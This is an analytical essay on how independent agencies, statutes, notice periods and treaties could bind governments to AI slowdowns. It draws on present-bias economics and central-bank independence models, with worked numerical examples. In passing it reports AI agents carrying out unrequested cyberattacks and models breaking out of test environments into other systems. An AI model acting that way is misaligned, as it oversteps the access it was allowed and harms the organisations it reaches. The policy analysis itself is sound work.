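# Independent agencies, legislation and treaties as commitment devices for AI slowdowns

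## Why a government may need to bind its later self

A commitment device is an arrangement someone makes now to make it hard or impossible to abandon a plan later. A saver uses one by locking money away until retirement. Governments use them when they give a central bank control of interest rates or sign a treaty that takes a year to leave. In AI policy, the plan is a slowdown, meaning any binding limit on how fast AI capabilities grow or are released, including a full pause.

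Suppose a government announces, sincerely, that in a year's time it will hold the largest AI training runs at their current size for twelve months so that safety testing can catch up. A year later, the models have improved about as fast as ministers expected, and the testing looks as valuable as it did before. But companies would now have to leave data centres idle this quarter, the lost growth would affect this year's budget, and the benefit is still a year away. The government decides not to go ahead and says next year would be a better time.

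The European Union did something close to this in 2026. Its AI Act, published in July 2024, set duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and many of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They were a burden that legislators had scheduled for later, though not a slowdown of frontier AI. As the date approached, the EU moved it to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, gives missing technical standards as one reason, since the standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, was less charitable and wrote that the EU had only given itself more time. Both accounts could be true, and nearly every real case presents the same difficulty.

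### Present bias and the reversal

Economists have a compact way to write down what went wrong in the imaginary case. Let *u* stand for the net benefit a government sees in a given year. Its valuation of a plan is then

$$U = u_{\text{now}} + \beta\,(\delta u_1 + \delta^2 u_2 + \delta^3 u_3 + \dots)$$

Here δ is the ordinary yearly discount factor, which shrinks a benefit a little more for each year of delay. β, which is below 1, reduces all future benefits and costs by the same proportion, whether they come next year or in the tenth year. The extra weight this gives the present is called present bias.

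Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, concluded that a person who makes the best possible plan today will generally not follow it later, even if every expectation behind it proves correct. Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, credits Strotz as the first economist to formalise a theory of commitment, and uses the β formula to study household saving. Laibson took the formula from a 1968 model by Phelps and Pollak of how one generation weighs the welfare of the next. A government's position is perhaps closer to that generation's than to a saver's.

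Suppose the slowdown causes a loss of 10 in the year it happens and a gain of 14 a year later. Suppose also that β is 0.6, a value Laibson used to draw an illustrative curve and not an estimate for any government, and that there is no other discounting (δ = 1). A year ahead, the loss and the gain are both in the future, so the government multiplies both by 0.6. It compares 6 with 8.4 and favours the slowdown. When the year arrives, the loss counts in full but the gain is still multiplied by 0.6, so the government compares 10 with 8.4 and refuses.

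The table sets this government beside two others that face the same slowdown.

| Government | A year ahead: cost against benefit | When the year arrives: cost against benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Present-biased (β = 0.6, δ = 1) | 6 against 8.4: plans the slowdown | 10 against 8.4: refuses |
| Weighs all years alike (β = 1, δ = 1) | 10 against 14: plans the slowdown | 10 against 14: goes ahead |
| Impatient at a steady rate (β = 1, δ = 0.6) | 6 against 5.04: no plan | 10 against 8.4: refuses |

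The steadily impatient government cares very little about the future, but its preferences stay consistent over time. It never wants the slowdown, however far off, so it has no plan for a commitment device to protect. Strotz proved more generally that plans stay consistent only if the discount rate is constant, because only a constant rate keeps the relative weight of any two years the same regardless of when they are compared.

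Strotz also distinguished between weighting a cost by its calendar date and weighting it by how far away that date is. A government may give extra weight to a cost that falls in an election year, but it gives that cost the same weight two years beforehand and can plan around it. Weighting leads a government to reverse its plan only if the weight changes as the date gets closer.

Only some slowdowns are at risk of reversal. Let *C* be the cost of a slowdown and *B* its benefit a year later. The government plans the slowdown if *B* is greater than *C*, but carries it out only if β*B* is greater than *C*. It therefore reverses itself when *B* is between *C* and *C*/β, which in the example means between 10 and about 16.7. It would carry out a slowdown worth 20 without a commitment device, and would not plan one worth 9.

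If the numbers stay the same, a government that refuses to slow down this year will sincerely plan to do so the next year, then refuse again. Laibson describes a saver who does this with an "aggressive savings plan". With AI, a government that postpones each December may eventually lose the chance to carry out the slowdown it keeps planning. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) argues that hardware proliferation, algorithmic progress and the release of catastrophically dangerous models could leave governments unable to restrain AI at all, and that nobody may be able to tell beforehand when that point has come.

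In Strotz's scheme, a government that foresees its own refusal has two options. It can precommit, by removing the later choice or attaching a penalty to refusal. Or it can use what Strotz called consistent planning, which means dropping every plan its later self would disobey and picking the best of the rest. Under consistent planning, the government in the example should not plan the slowdown, because it would later disobey the plan, so a slowdown worth 14 at a cost of 10 never happens.

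This reasoning treats a government as if it were a person, but the evidence Laibson cites for present bias comes from experiments on people and animals. For a government, β is better read as shorthand for several pressures with a similar effect. Ministers answer for this year's losses and may have left office before the gains arrive. The companies that would lose money also know who they are and can lobby, while most of the people who would gain don't know who they are.

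It also isn't obvious that the earlier judgement is the one to respect. The political scientist Pelc (2026) illustrates the problem in *Ulysses Unbound* with a story from the *Odyssey*. Ulysses orders his crew to tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and later begs for release. Pelc asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. Strotz found no clean answer, since he saw a person over time as "an infinity of individuals" with competing claims. He suggested trusting people's choices about future dates as long as none of those dates is close. Applied to governments, that favours the long-run judgement, meaning the choice a government would make if it weighed this period and later periods equally (β = 1). In the example, the long-run judgement is to slow down, since 14 exceeds 10. Someone who thinks the benefit is 9 will reach a different verdict,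 and theory about present bias can't settle that disagreement.

### What a commitment device changes

A commitment device changes the choice a government faces when it would otherwise refuse to keep its commitment. The political theorist Jon Elster lists the main methods in *Ulysses Revisited* (2000), the first chapter of his book *Ulysses Unbound*: people remove an option, attach a penalty to it, delay access to it, or keep themselves from learning that it exists. Governments have little use for the last method, but they can use the other three.

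A delay can bind without any penalty. In Laibson's model, the saver holds an asset that takes one period to sell. A similar rule could require the government in the example to announce its exit from the slowdown a year in advance. To avoid next year's slowdown, it would then have to give notice now, when it compares 6 with 8.4 and does not want to leave. By the time it does want to leave, the costly year has begun and the exit would come too late.

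That result depends on the government obeying the rule about notice. Laibson saw a related obstacle for private savers, whose later selves can renegotiate a contract that forces them to save. American courts will also generally not enforce a penalty whose only purpose is to deter, because the other party has lost nothing. A government's position is weaker still, since it can usually change the law that binds it. An override is any later act by which a government suspends, repeals, defunds, ignores or leaves the device, and for most devices at least one such act is legal. The device can still discourage an override, and how strongly it must do so depends on the gap between the cost and the discounted benefit on the day.

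Proposals for holding a government to a slowdown fall into three families:

- **Agency.** The government gives the decision to a body whose head puts more weight on safety than the government does, much as economists proposed for the inflation problem that Kydland and Prescott described in the 1970s.
- **Statute.** The legislature writes the slowdown into law in advance, so that it takes effect without a new vote or is harder to repeal than an ordinary act.
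- **Treaty.** The government makes its promise to other states, which can retaliate or stop complying themselves if it leaves.

### Who binds whom

The idea that a state can bind itself, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast, is old. The second chapter of Elster's *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) quotes Spinoza on the Persians, who worshipped their kings as gods but gave them no power to repeal established laws. Elster had once taken fairly seriously the view that constitutions are a form of self-binding. In the preface, he credits his change of mind to a remark by his mentor, the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip, that the constraints people seek in politics are always meant for others. Elster thought this too stark, but closer to the truth than the idea that self-binding is the essence of constitution-making. He pointed out that Ulysses also constrained his rowers, by putting wax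 in their ears.

This distinction matters for AI. Every slowdown is meant to bind companies, but the harder question is whether the government that accepts the device is also the one it will bind. Suppose the government in the example loses an election, and its successor believes that the slowdown brings only 9. The successor would refuse however far off the slowdown was and whatever the value of β, because 9 is less than 10. Its refusal would reflect a different estimate of the benefit, not a lapse of self-control. A device that binds this successor lets one set of people overrule another, and that needs its own defence, for instance that the harm would be irreversible or that voters had endorsed the plan.

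Strotz imagined a family of brothers in which the oldest controls the income of an estate and dies within the year, leaving control to the next. The brother in charge may well want an irrevocable trust, but Strotz did not claim to have settled whether the others should welcome it.

Seip's remark also applies to motives. A party that expects to lose power may vote for a strict device because its opponents will bear the burden, and a state may sign a treaty mostly to restrain its rivals. Such devices can still be effective, but adopting one is poor evidence that a legislature feared its own impatience.

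### When a refusal is not impatience

Strotz thought the puzzle was why people do not precommit more often. His answer was that people who are uncertain about what they will want, or what will be possible, will give something up to keep their options open. Recent AI politics gives reasons to take this explanation seriously.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. It replaced that policy in February (Anthropic 2026). Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that one executive said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and that a board member wrote that the new system avoided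 tying the company to the mast. Perhaps the only change was that the company's costs from pausing had become immediate. But a pause improves safety less if rivals do not match it, so the benefit may have fallen as well.

New information can also move someone towards a slowdown. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in June 2026 that more aggressive rules might become necessary, perhaps soon, but that "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves". Three months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) called for slowing the growth of capabilities. Two developments had persuaded him: AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He still thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to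 teach researchers much about aligning stronger ones. On that view, a plan to slow down later can be reasonable rather than a sign of present bias.

A later government may refuse to go through with an AI slowdown because it is impatient, because it has new information, or because a rival has advanced. A commitment device that blocks refusal out of impatience blocks the other two kinds just as firmly, because all three are legally the same act.

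### What counts as evidence that a device binds

Strotz remarked that people who precommit should expect to regret it later, at least for a moment, since otherwise precommitment "would have had no purpose". So a commitment device has been shown to bind a government only if the government later had reason to abandon it and kept it anyway.

In the running example, suppose the slowdown turns out to cost 5 instead of 10 because demand for new models is weak that year. The government compares 5 with 8.4 and goes ahead with the slowdown. An observer sees the promise kept and credits the device, but the government would have slowed down without it. Even a promise kept for many years is therefore little evidence that the device works if keeping it never became costly.

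A device can bind a government that never tries to override it, because the attempt would obviously fail or be too damaging. The sign to look for is therefore the burden of complying rather than a public fight. But a government may also keep a burdensome promise simply because it is patient, in which case the device made no difference. The most convincing cases are those in which the government showed that it wanted to get out, for example by asking for an exemption or drafting a repeal, but stayed in.

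AI policy offers few such tests so far. In the United States there has been little to test: Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms that President Trump and the AI companies reached in September as to press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves. Most of the evidence has to come from older fields such as central banking, public budgets, energy, the environment and arms control. Four questions make those cases comparable:

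1. Did the costly moment come?
2. Did the government override the device?
3. By what route?
4. After how long?

The dates that the EU's AI Act set for its high-risk rules can serve as a first case of a commitment device, though a weak one. Weeks before the rules were due to apply, when the commitment was about to become harder to keep, the EU postponed the duties but did not repeal them. It did so through an ordinary amending law, which Parliament approved on 16 June 2026, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026). The Council, where the member governments sit, had given its final approval by 29 June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The original dates had lasted a little under two years.

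## Choosing what to slow and how costly a breach should be

The EU could postpone its rules for high-risk AI with an ordinary amending law. A government that wants a stronger device has to decide early on which activity the rule limits and what a later government loses by breaking it. These choices are connected, because some limits are far more burdensome to obey than others and so need a stronger device.

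### What a rule can restrict

A slowdown can restrict any activity from buying chips to selling a finished product. Ideally, an outsider could measure the restricted activity, companies could not easily get around the limit, and the limit would still mean the same thing three years later. None of the activities usually considered meets all three conditions.

| Restricted activity | Can an outsider measure it? | Likely evasion | How soon the measure goes stale |
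|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (the number of calculations that training a model takes) | Roughly, from chips and power use; precisely only with company records | Splitting one run into several, or improving the model after the main run | Within a year or two, as algorithms improve |
| Chip or data-centre capacity | Mostly, since large sites are hard to hide | Building or renting abroad | More slowly, as chips improve |
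| Automated AI research | Only with access inside the company | Relabelling capability work as safety work | Slowly, if the rule covers a purpose and not a list of tasks |
| Model release | Yes | Using the model in-house | Slowly |
| Deployment for particular uses | Partly, since private use is hard to see | Running a copied model privately | Whenever new uses appear |

The EU's AI Act already uses training compute to distinguish the makers of general-purpose models from the firms that adapt them, according to *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025). But better algorithms and data let a company get a stronger model from the same compute. If these improvements have driven about half of recent progress, which is only a rough guess, a cap on compute would not restrict that half.

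Computing capacity is easier to count. Sandra Wachter, who studies technology regulation at Oxford, suggested limiting the electricity, water and other resources that data centres can use (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*). But the chips that train new models also run existing ones, so a cap on capacity affects ordinary customers as well as researchers. If chip design keeps improving while the cap is in place, lifting it could produce a sudden jump in capability.

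A model's release is the easiest event to observe, but a rule on release doesn't cover what a company does with the model beforehand, including testing. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, mentions four cases in which Anthropic's models got into other organisations' systems from test environments. Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed testing incidents.

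Automated AI research, also called recursive self-improvement, means using AI models to build better AI models. It is perhaps the most important thing to limit and the hardest to define. Anthropic's chief executive, quoted in Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), describes a spectrum. It runs from using models to write code for filtering data, which companies have done for years, to a model building its successor with no human involved, which no model can yet do.

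Outsiders can't tell where on that spectrum a company is working, so Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, outside experts with much the same access as employees. He considers them the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Huamani and Chan report that Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution was more cautious, saying that such auditing is "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" until companies firm up and publish their commitments.

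### Amodei's four levels of agreement

Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026 also described several agreements that the United States and its rivals might reach. Huamani and Chan list them from the easiest to the hardest:

1. **Narrow bans** on obviously dangerous uses, such as producing biological weapons.
2. **Shared testing** of models before release, possibly through a global standards body.
3. **A "speed limit"** on recursive self-improvement.
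4. **Full pacing**, or even a pause, in which governments substantially limit the overall rate of AI development.

Narrow bans and shared testing apply to uses and releases, many of which other countries can see, but they would do little to slow the growth of capabilities unless the tests could block a model. A speed limit would slow that growth, but a government would need access inside foreign companies to check compliance. Full pacing isn't yet a rule, because "the overall rate of AI development" has no agreed unit. Whoever drafts the rule would have to use compute, capacity or some score of what models can do instead.

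Amodei argues for the speed limit on the grounds that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" sacrifices little strategic advantage and may greatly improve safety. In the running example's terms, he expects a low cost and a high benefit. If he is right, a government might need only a weak commitment device, because even without one it would carry out a slowdown worth 14 whenever the cost was below 8.4.

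Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, outlines a law under which a significantly more capable model could not help improve later ones for an initial 60 to 90 days, and an agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself. Häggström, a critic who wants companies to stop outright, supposed that six more generations of models would come between the start of full self-improvement and the point of no return. Anthropic's wait would then add 84 days in total, and the proposed law would add 360 to 540, which is substantially longer but still a short time for solving alignment.

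The September essay quickly won support. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry should pace the frontier and promised outside evaluators the same kind of access, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also backed it within hours, but Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*).

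It is hard to know how much this support is worth. Altman acknowledged that safety measures have significant costs and said pacing would be worth them, but he added that progress would stay rapid. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya read the essay as a bid to concentrate power in Anthropic. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, objected to a few firms in one country agreeing on limits under an antitrust waiver. The executives were also endorsing sacrifices that mostly lay in the future, which is when a present-biased planner finds a slowdown attractive.

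Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic has since postponed the main training of its next models from November to January and paused general releases of new frontier models until its safeguards against misuse improve. But according to Parekh, Amodei calls these steps experiments rather than permanent commitments, so the company can drop them without breaking a promise.

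### How large the override cost should be

Suppose a government has chosen what to restrict. The slowdown still brings a benefit of 14 a year later, and β is still 0.6, but nobody knows its cost, *c*, beforehand. By its long-run judgement, the government should go ahead whenever *c* is below 14. On the day, its present bias means it goes ahead only if *c* is below 8.4. A commitment device is useful when *c* is between 8.4 and 14.

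Now let the government lose an amount *K*, in the same year, if it overrides the device. Obeying gives it 8.4 − *c*, and overriding gives it −*K*. It therefore obeys as long as *c* is below 8.4 + *K*. To raise that limit to 14, *K* has to be 5.6, or in general

$$K = (1-\beta)B = 0.4 \times 14 = 5.6$$

where *B* is the benefit. With this override cost, the impatient government overrides in exactly the cases in which a patient one would have declined the slowdown.

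| Override cost, felt at once | Same deterrent, felt a year later | Government overrides when *c* exceeds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8.4 | Abandons many slowdowns worth having |
| 1.6 | 2.7 | 10 | Just holds in the original example |
| 5.6 | 9.3 | 14 | Matches the long-run judgement |
| 10 | 16.7 | 18.4 | Carries out some slowdowns not worth having |

Penalties that arrive late have to be bigger because the government discounts the future. A loss that comes a year after the override must be 5.6 / 0.6, or about 9.3, to have the same effect as an immediate loss of 5.6. This is a problem because many of the penalties a government could face are slow. Courts take time to rule, other states take time to retaliate, and voters may wait years for an election. Ministers face an immediate penalty if a device forces them to win a difficult public vote before they can override.

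It also matters who bears the loss. Suppose *c* is 15, so that the slowdown would leave the country 1 worse off. If the government overrides it and the penalty destroys 5.6 of the country's wealth, the country is worse off than if the government had obeyed. The penalty should therefore fall on the people who make the decision, through lost votes or standing, or else be a payment that does some good elsewhere.

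The formula needs a value for β, which nobody has measured for a government. If β were really 0.8, an override cost of 2.8 would be enough, and a cost of 5.6 would hold the government to the slowdown until *c* reached 16.8. So a designer who overestimates the government's impatience binds it too tightly.

### Using a notice period instead

A notice period avoids most of this guesswork. In the original example, a government that must announce its exit a year ahead compares 6 with 8.4 and stays, even without a penalty.

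More generally, the government compares 0.6*c* with 0.6 × 14. β cancels out, so the government gives notice only if it expects *c* to exceed 14. The designer doesn't need to know β, or even the benefit. If the slowdown lasts several years, the government makes the same comparison each year for the year ahead.

Many treaties have notice clauses. But if ministers can ignore the notice period, or repeal it with the same vote that ends the slowdown, they are back to comparing 10 with 8.4. They must then lose more than 1.6 by ignoring the clause.

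The notice period can also be too short. Suppose a slowdown runs from January to December, with its cost and benefit spread evenly over the year, and the notice period is three months. On 1 January the government can no longer avoid the first quarter, but it can still avoid the other three, which have a cost of 7.5 and a benefit of 10.5, or 6.3 after discounting. If ministers treat the whole of this year's budget as the present, they give notice that day and leave by April. A notice period has to be at least as long as the time that the government treats as "now", which could be a quarter, a budget year or the time left before an election.

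A long notice period is hard to accept for AI. According to Parekh, Amodei thinks the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another and their lead over China seldom exceeds six to twelve months. A government that has to wait a year could lose its whole lead before its exit takes effect. One compromise is to allow free exit after a year's notice and immediate exit at an override cost of 5.6, so that the government could still respond to an emergency.

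### The White House accord

At the other extreme is a promise that costs almost nothing to break. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being Trump's preferred name for AI. Companies that train and deploy frontier models agreed to four layers of oversight, which Mascellino describes:

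- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during both training and deployment;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes what they reveal.

The accord is voluntary, creates no new regulatory requirements and sets no penalties. It leaves open whether Congress should turn the measures into law. Trump called it morally binding. His adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called the pact only "a start", Basu reported.

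A public deadline would make such a promise somewhat stronger. If companies had to name an outside auditor by a set date, anyone could check whether they had done so, and a company that hadn't would be embarrassed. If the embarrassment were worth 1 on the example's scale, a company would sacrifice up to 9.4 to keep its promise, instead of 8.4. But hiring an auditor is cheap for companies of this size, so they would probably do it, and this would be little evidence that they would keep an expensive promise. The accord also doesn't limit how fast capabilities grow, and the government didn't commit to any slowdown, so a later president would have none to abandon.

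### When weak rules do harm

Laufer and colleagues built a model in which a weak rule can be worse than none. One company develops a general-purpose AI system and decides how much safety to build in. A second company adapts the system for a particular use and can add more safety. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. The two share revenue that rises with the safety of the finished product.

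In the simplest version, with the revenue split equally, each company adds 0.25 to safety and the product reaches 0.5. If a regulator requires a safety level of 0.49 from the adapting company alone, the developer can stop spending on safety, because the adapter must then supply the full 0.49 and still just about breaks even. Final safety drops from 0.5 to 0.49, and the developer's profit rises from about 0.19 to about 0.25. Laufer and colleagues proved that, with costs of this kind, some weak requirement has this effect for any revenue split that gives both companies a share.

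A stronger rule on both companies has the opposite effect. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the finished product must reach 1, each company adds 0.5. Safety doubles, and each company's profit rises from about 0.19 to 0.25.

The companies couldn't rely on trust to uphold this deal. Once the developer had put in its 0.5, the adapter would earn more by adding 0.25 than the 0.5 it had promised, and the developer would end up worse off than if it had never made the deal. So both would prefer a regulator to bind them, and would even pay for it. Anthropic's position in June 2026 fits this logic. Fortune (2026) reported that the company would support a pause if several leading labs in several countries agreed to stop under the same conditions.

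The model doesn't closely match an AI slowdown. Its companies are partners in a supply chain, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic are rivals, and its regulator enforces the rules strictly and never changes its mind. It gives a reason why companies might ask for binding rules, but it doesn't show whether a government would keep them. It is still relevant to choosing what to restrict, because a modest rule that covers only deployment, and leaves the developers of the underlying AI models unrestricted, is closest to the case in which regulation backfires.

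### When a binding rule locks in a mistake

The main objection to a strong device is that the slowdown could turn out to be a mistake, and a device that no government could escape would make that mistake last. Safety researchers might learn less if they could test their ideas only on older models, and development might move to less careful companies or countries. Amodei still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

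The override cost of 5.6 partly addresses this, because it protects against impatience without making exit impossible. If a rival's advance raises the cost of staying slow to 15, the government accepts the penalty and leaves the commitment, which is also the right choice by its long-run judgement.

The answer is weaker when the news is about the benefit. Suppose *c* is 10, as in the original example, and researchers discover that the slowdown is worth only 9. The slowdown should now end, but the government compares 10 with 11 (5.4 plus the override cost of 5.6) and continues. It would leave only if the benefit fell below about 7.3. A notice period works better if the news comes early enough, because the government would then compare 6 with 5.4 and announce its exit.

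The override cost could instead shrink as the expected benefit falls. Someone would then have to estimate the benefit, and a government that already wants to leave would have a reason to give a low estimate.

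## Giving the decision to an agency more cautious than the government

A government could delegate both estimating the benefit of a slowdown and making the decision to a conservative agency, meaning one whose head puts more weight on the protected goal than the government does. Economists developed this idea for inflation in the 1970s and 1980s, and their model can be used to calculate how cautious the head should be.

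### The inflation problem

In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained why a well-meaning government may break its word even if it isn't impatient and has learned nothing new. In one of their examples, a government would prefer that nobody lived on a flood plain, so it announces that it won't build flood defences there. But people can see that once the houses exist, protecting them will be worth the money, so they build anyway, and the government pays for the defences after all.

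Governments face a similar problem with inflation. Employers and unions agree on wages in advance, based on the inflation they expect. After that, a little extra inflation makes labour cheaper and firms hire more people, so the government is tempted to allow it. Unions foresee this and ask for higher wages from the start, so the country gets the extra inflation without the extra jobs.

Robert Barro and David Gordon turned this story into a formal model in 1983. In a common version, the government wants to minimise the loss

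$$L = \pi^2 + \lambda\,(x - g)^2, \qquad x = \pi - \pi^e + \varepsilon$$

π is inflation, π^e is the inflation wage-setters expected, and *x* is the output gap, or how far output is above its normal level. The government wants output to be *g* above normal, perhaps because taxes keep the normal level too low. λ is the weight it puts on output relative to inflation. The shock ε, such as an oil crisis, averages zero and arrives after wage-setters have signed their contracts but before the government acts.

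With expectations already settled, the government does best by choosing

$$\pi = \frac{\lambda\,(\pi^e + g - \varepsilon)}{1+\lambda}$$

Wage-setters can do this calculation too. The only expectation that turns out right on average is π^e = λ*g*, and substituting it gives

$$\pi = \lambda g - \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\,\varepsilon$$

The first term is pure waste, because everyone expected that inflation and so it did not raise output. The second term is useful because it is the government's response to shocks, which lets only a fraction 1/(1+λ) of each shock reach output.

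### Rogoff's cautious banker

In *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985), Kenneth Rogoff proposed giving the decision to a central banker who cares less about output than society does. A smaller λ reduces both terms, so average inflation falls, but the banker also does less to soften recessions.

To see how far to go, let society's λ, the target *g* and the variance of the shocks all equal 1, and let *b* be the banker's own weight on output. Society's expected loss is then

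$$E[L] = 1 + b^2 + \frac{1 + b^2}{(1+b)^2}$$

| Who sets inflation | Average inflation | Share of each shock that reaches output | Society's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government (weight 1) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| Banker who cares only about inflation (weight 0) | 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Best banker (weight about 0.31) | 0.31 | 0.76 | 1.73 |
| Government whose promises everyone believes | 0 | 0.50 | 1.50 |

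So society should appoint a banker who cares about output roughly a third as much as it does. A banker who cares only about inflation would still do better than the government here, but would do worse if the variance of the shocks were above 2.

In *Risks to Central-Bank Independence*, Rogoff (2021) looks back on this trade-off between credibility and flexibility as the central result. He gives the cautionary example of Milton Friedman's proposal to write a fixed growth rate for the money supply into the US constitution. Friedman did not foresee how much payment systems would change, and the rule would have become a serious mistake. A cap on training compute written into law today could become a mistake in much the same way.

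### How cautious an AI official should be

In the running example, a slowdown costs *c* now and brings a benefit of 14 one year later. Suppose the official in charge is as impatient as the government, with β = 0.6. To act on the long-run judgement, this official has to value the benefit at 1/β (about 1.67) times its true worth, because 0.6 × (1/0.6) × 14 = 14. The official then slows AI whenever the cost is below 14.

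The same official also handles the case where a fixed override cost fails. If researchers discover that the benefit is only 9, the official lifts the limit because the cost of 10 is higher.

An official who weights the benefit 2.5 times would slow AI at any cost up to 21, which is too far. How much harm that does depends on how often costs are high. Suppose that *c* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 28:

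| Who decides | Slows AI when the cost is below | Average net gain |
|---|---|---|
| Government (β = 0.6) | 8.4 | 2.94 |
| Official who weights the benefit 1.67 times | 14 | 3.50 |
| Official who weights the benefit 2.5 times | 21 | 2.63 |
| Official who ignores the cost | 28 (always slows) | 0 |

On these assumptions, any official who weights the benefit by more than about 2.33 does worse than the impatient government, so delegation can backfire. Without a measured value of β, whoever makes the appointment can't calculate the right weight and has to guess from a candidate's record.

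The timing of the appointment also matters. A year before the slowdown, the government sincerely wants an official who will carry it out. If the post falls vacant after the slowdown has begun to hurt, the same government has a reason to appoint someone less cautious.

A long term of office removes the need to find an unusually cautious official. Unlike many ministers, an official with a seven-year term will probably still be in office to take the credit or the blame when the results arrive. If the long term raises the official's β to 1, an official with ordinary preferences will slow AI at any cost below 14. But the term has to be longer than the wait for the benefit, and it also prolongs a bad appointment. Combining a long term with a cautious appointee, both at full strength, would overcorrect, since an official with β = 1 who also gave the benefit 1.67 times its ordinary weight would slow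 AI at any cost up to 23.3.

### Overrides and contracts

In Susanne Lohmann's *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992), the government can overrule the cautious central banker, but incurs a loss if it does. In normal times, it would gain too little from overruling to justify that loss. In an extreme situation, overruling would be worthwhile, so the banker moves just far enough towards the policy the government wants to avoid being overruled.

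The inflation example illustrates this, using the best banker, a penalty of 1 to the government for overruling the banker, and expected inflation held at 0.31 for simplicity. In a year without a shock, the banker sets inflation at 0.31 and the government would like about 0.65. Overruling would reduce the government's loss by only 0.24 before the penalty, so the government leaves the banker alone. In a deep recession (ε = −2), the banker would like 0.78 and the government 1.65. Overruling would then reduce the government's loss by about 1.52 before the penalty, so the banker raises inflation to about 0.95, where the government no longer gains by overruling.

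In Lohmann's model, the government never uses its power to override the agency. An agency that has never been overridden may have been giving in to the government, so the absence of overrides is weak evidence that it is independent.

With the override cost of 5.6 derived earlier, the government can be less exact in choosing an official to decide on AI slowdowns. An official willing to slow AI at any cost up to 21 will do so only up to 14, knowing that the government would override a slowdown that cost more. The threat of an override does not correct an official who is too lax, so a government that can keep an override cost in place should probably err towards caution when appointing one.

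*Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers* (Carl Walsh, 1995) instead proposes a banker who has the same preferences as society but loses some pay for every point of inflation. With the numbers above, a penalty worth 2 per point removes the inflation bias entirely. Because the penalty per point is the same in good years and bad, it doesn't discourage the banker from responding to shocks. Society's loss therefore falls to 1.50, the same as under a government whose promises everyone believes.

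Herrendorf and Lockwood showed in *Rogoff's 'Conservative' Central Banker Restored* that appointing a cautious central banker can still help even when the banker is bound by a contract. In their model, wage-setters learn something about the coming shock before they sign wage contracts, so the inflation bias changes from one period to the next. If the banker's contract and targets can't remove that changing part, society still gains from a banker who cares more about inflation than it does. The pressure to abandon an AI slowdown would also vary, with the business cycle and with every rival's release, which is a reason to want a cautious person in charge as well as good incentives.

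### McCallum's objection

Bennett McCallum argued in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central-Bank Independence* (1995) that such contracts only relocate the problem, because the government has to enforce them. The government also wanted the extra inflation, and it can decline to apply the penalty.

The objection applies equally to AI. If the agency orders the slowdown that costs 10, the government would gain 1.6 by overriding it. If dismissing the official or repealing the agency's powers costs less than 1.6, the government would do so and the agency would achieve nothing.

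Rogoff had met a version of this complaint a decade before. By his account, referees of his 1985 paper called an independent central bank a "superficial veil" that the government could strip away when convenient. He replies that setting up the bank creates frictions and barriers to interference, and that these may be enough. Ministers can abandon a planned slowdown simply by never acting on it, but if an agency holds the decision, they have to dismiss somebody, pass a law or publicly countermand an order, each of which takes time and attracts attention. If the process takes a year, it gives others a year's notice that the slowdown may end.

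McCallum's own solution for central banks was to recognise that they can't fool people on average and to stop trying. That doesn't carry over to AI, because a government gains nothing from inflation that everybody expects, but it does avoid a loss of 10 this year if it cancels a slowdown.

### Where the comparison with inflation fails

The inflation bias doesn't depend on present bias. A government with β = 1 would still produce average inflation of λ*g*, because the inflation bias comes from wage-setters' expectations. Rogoff's banker helps by changing those expectations, so society benefits as soon as people trust the banker. The cautious AI official instead corrects for present bias, and society benefits only if the official actually imposes the limit despite its downsides.

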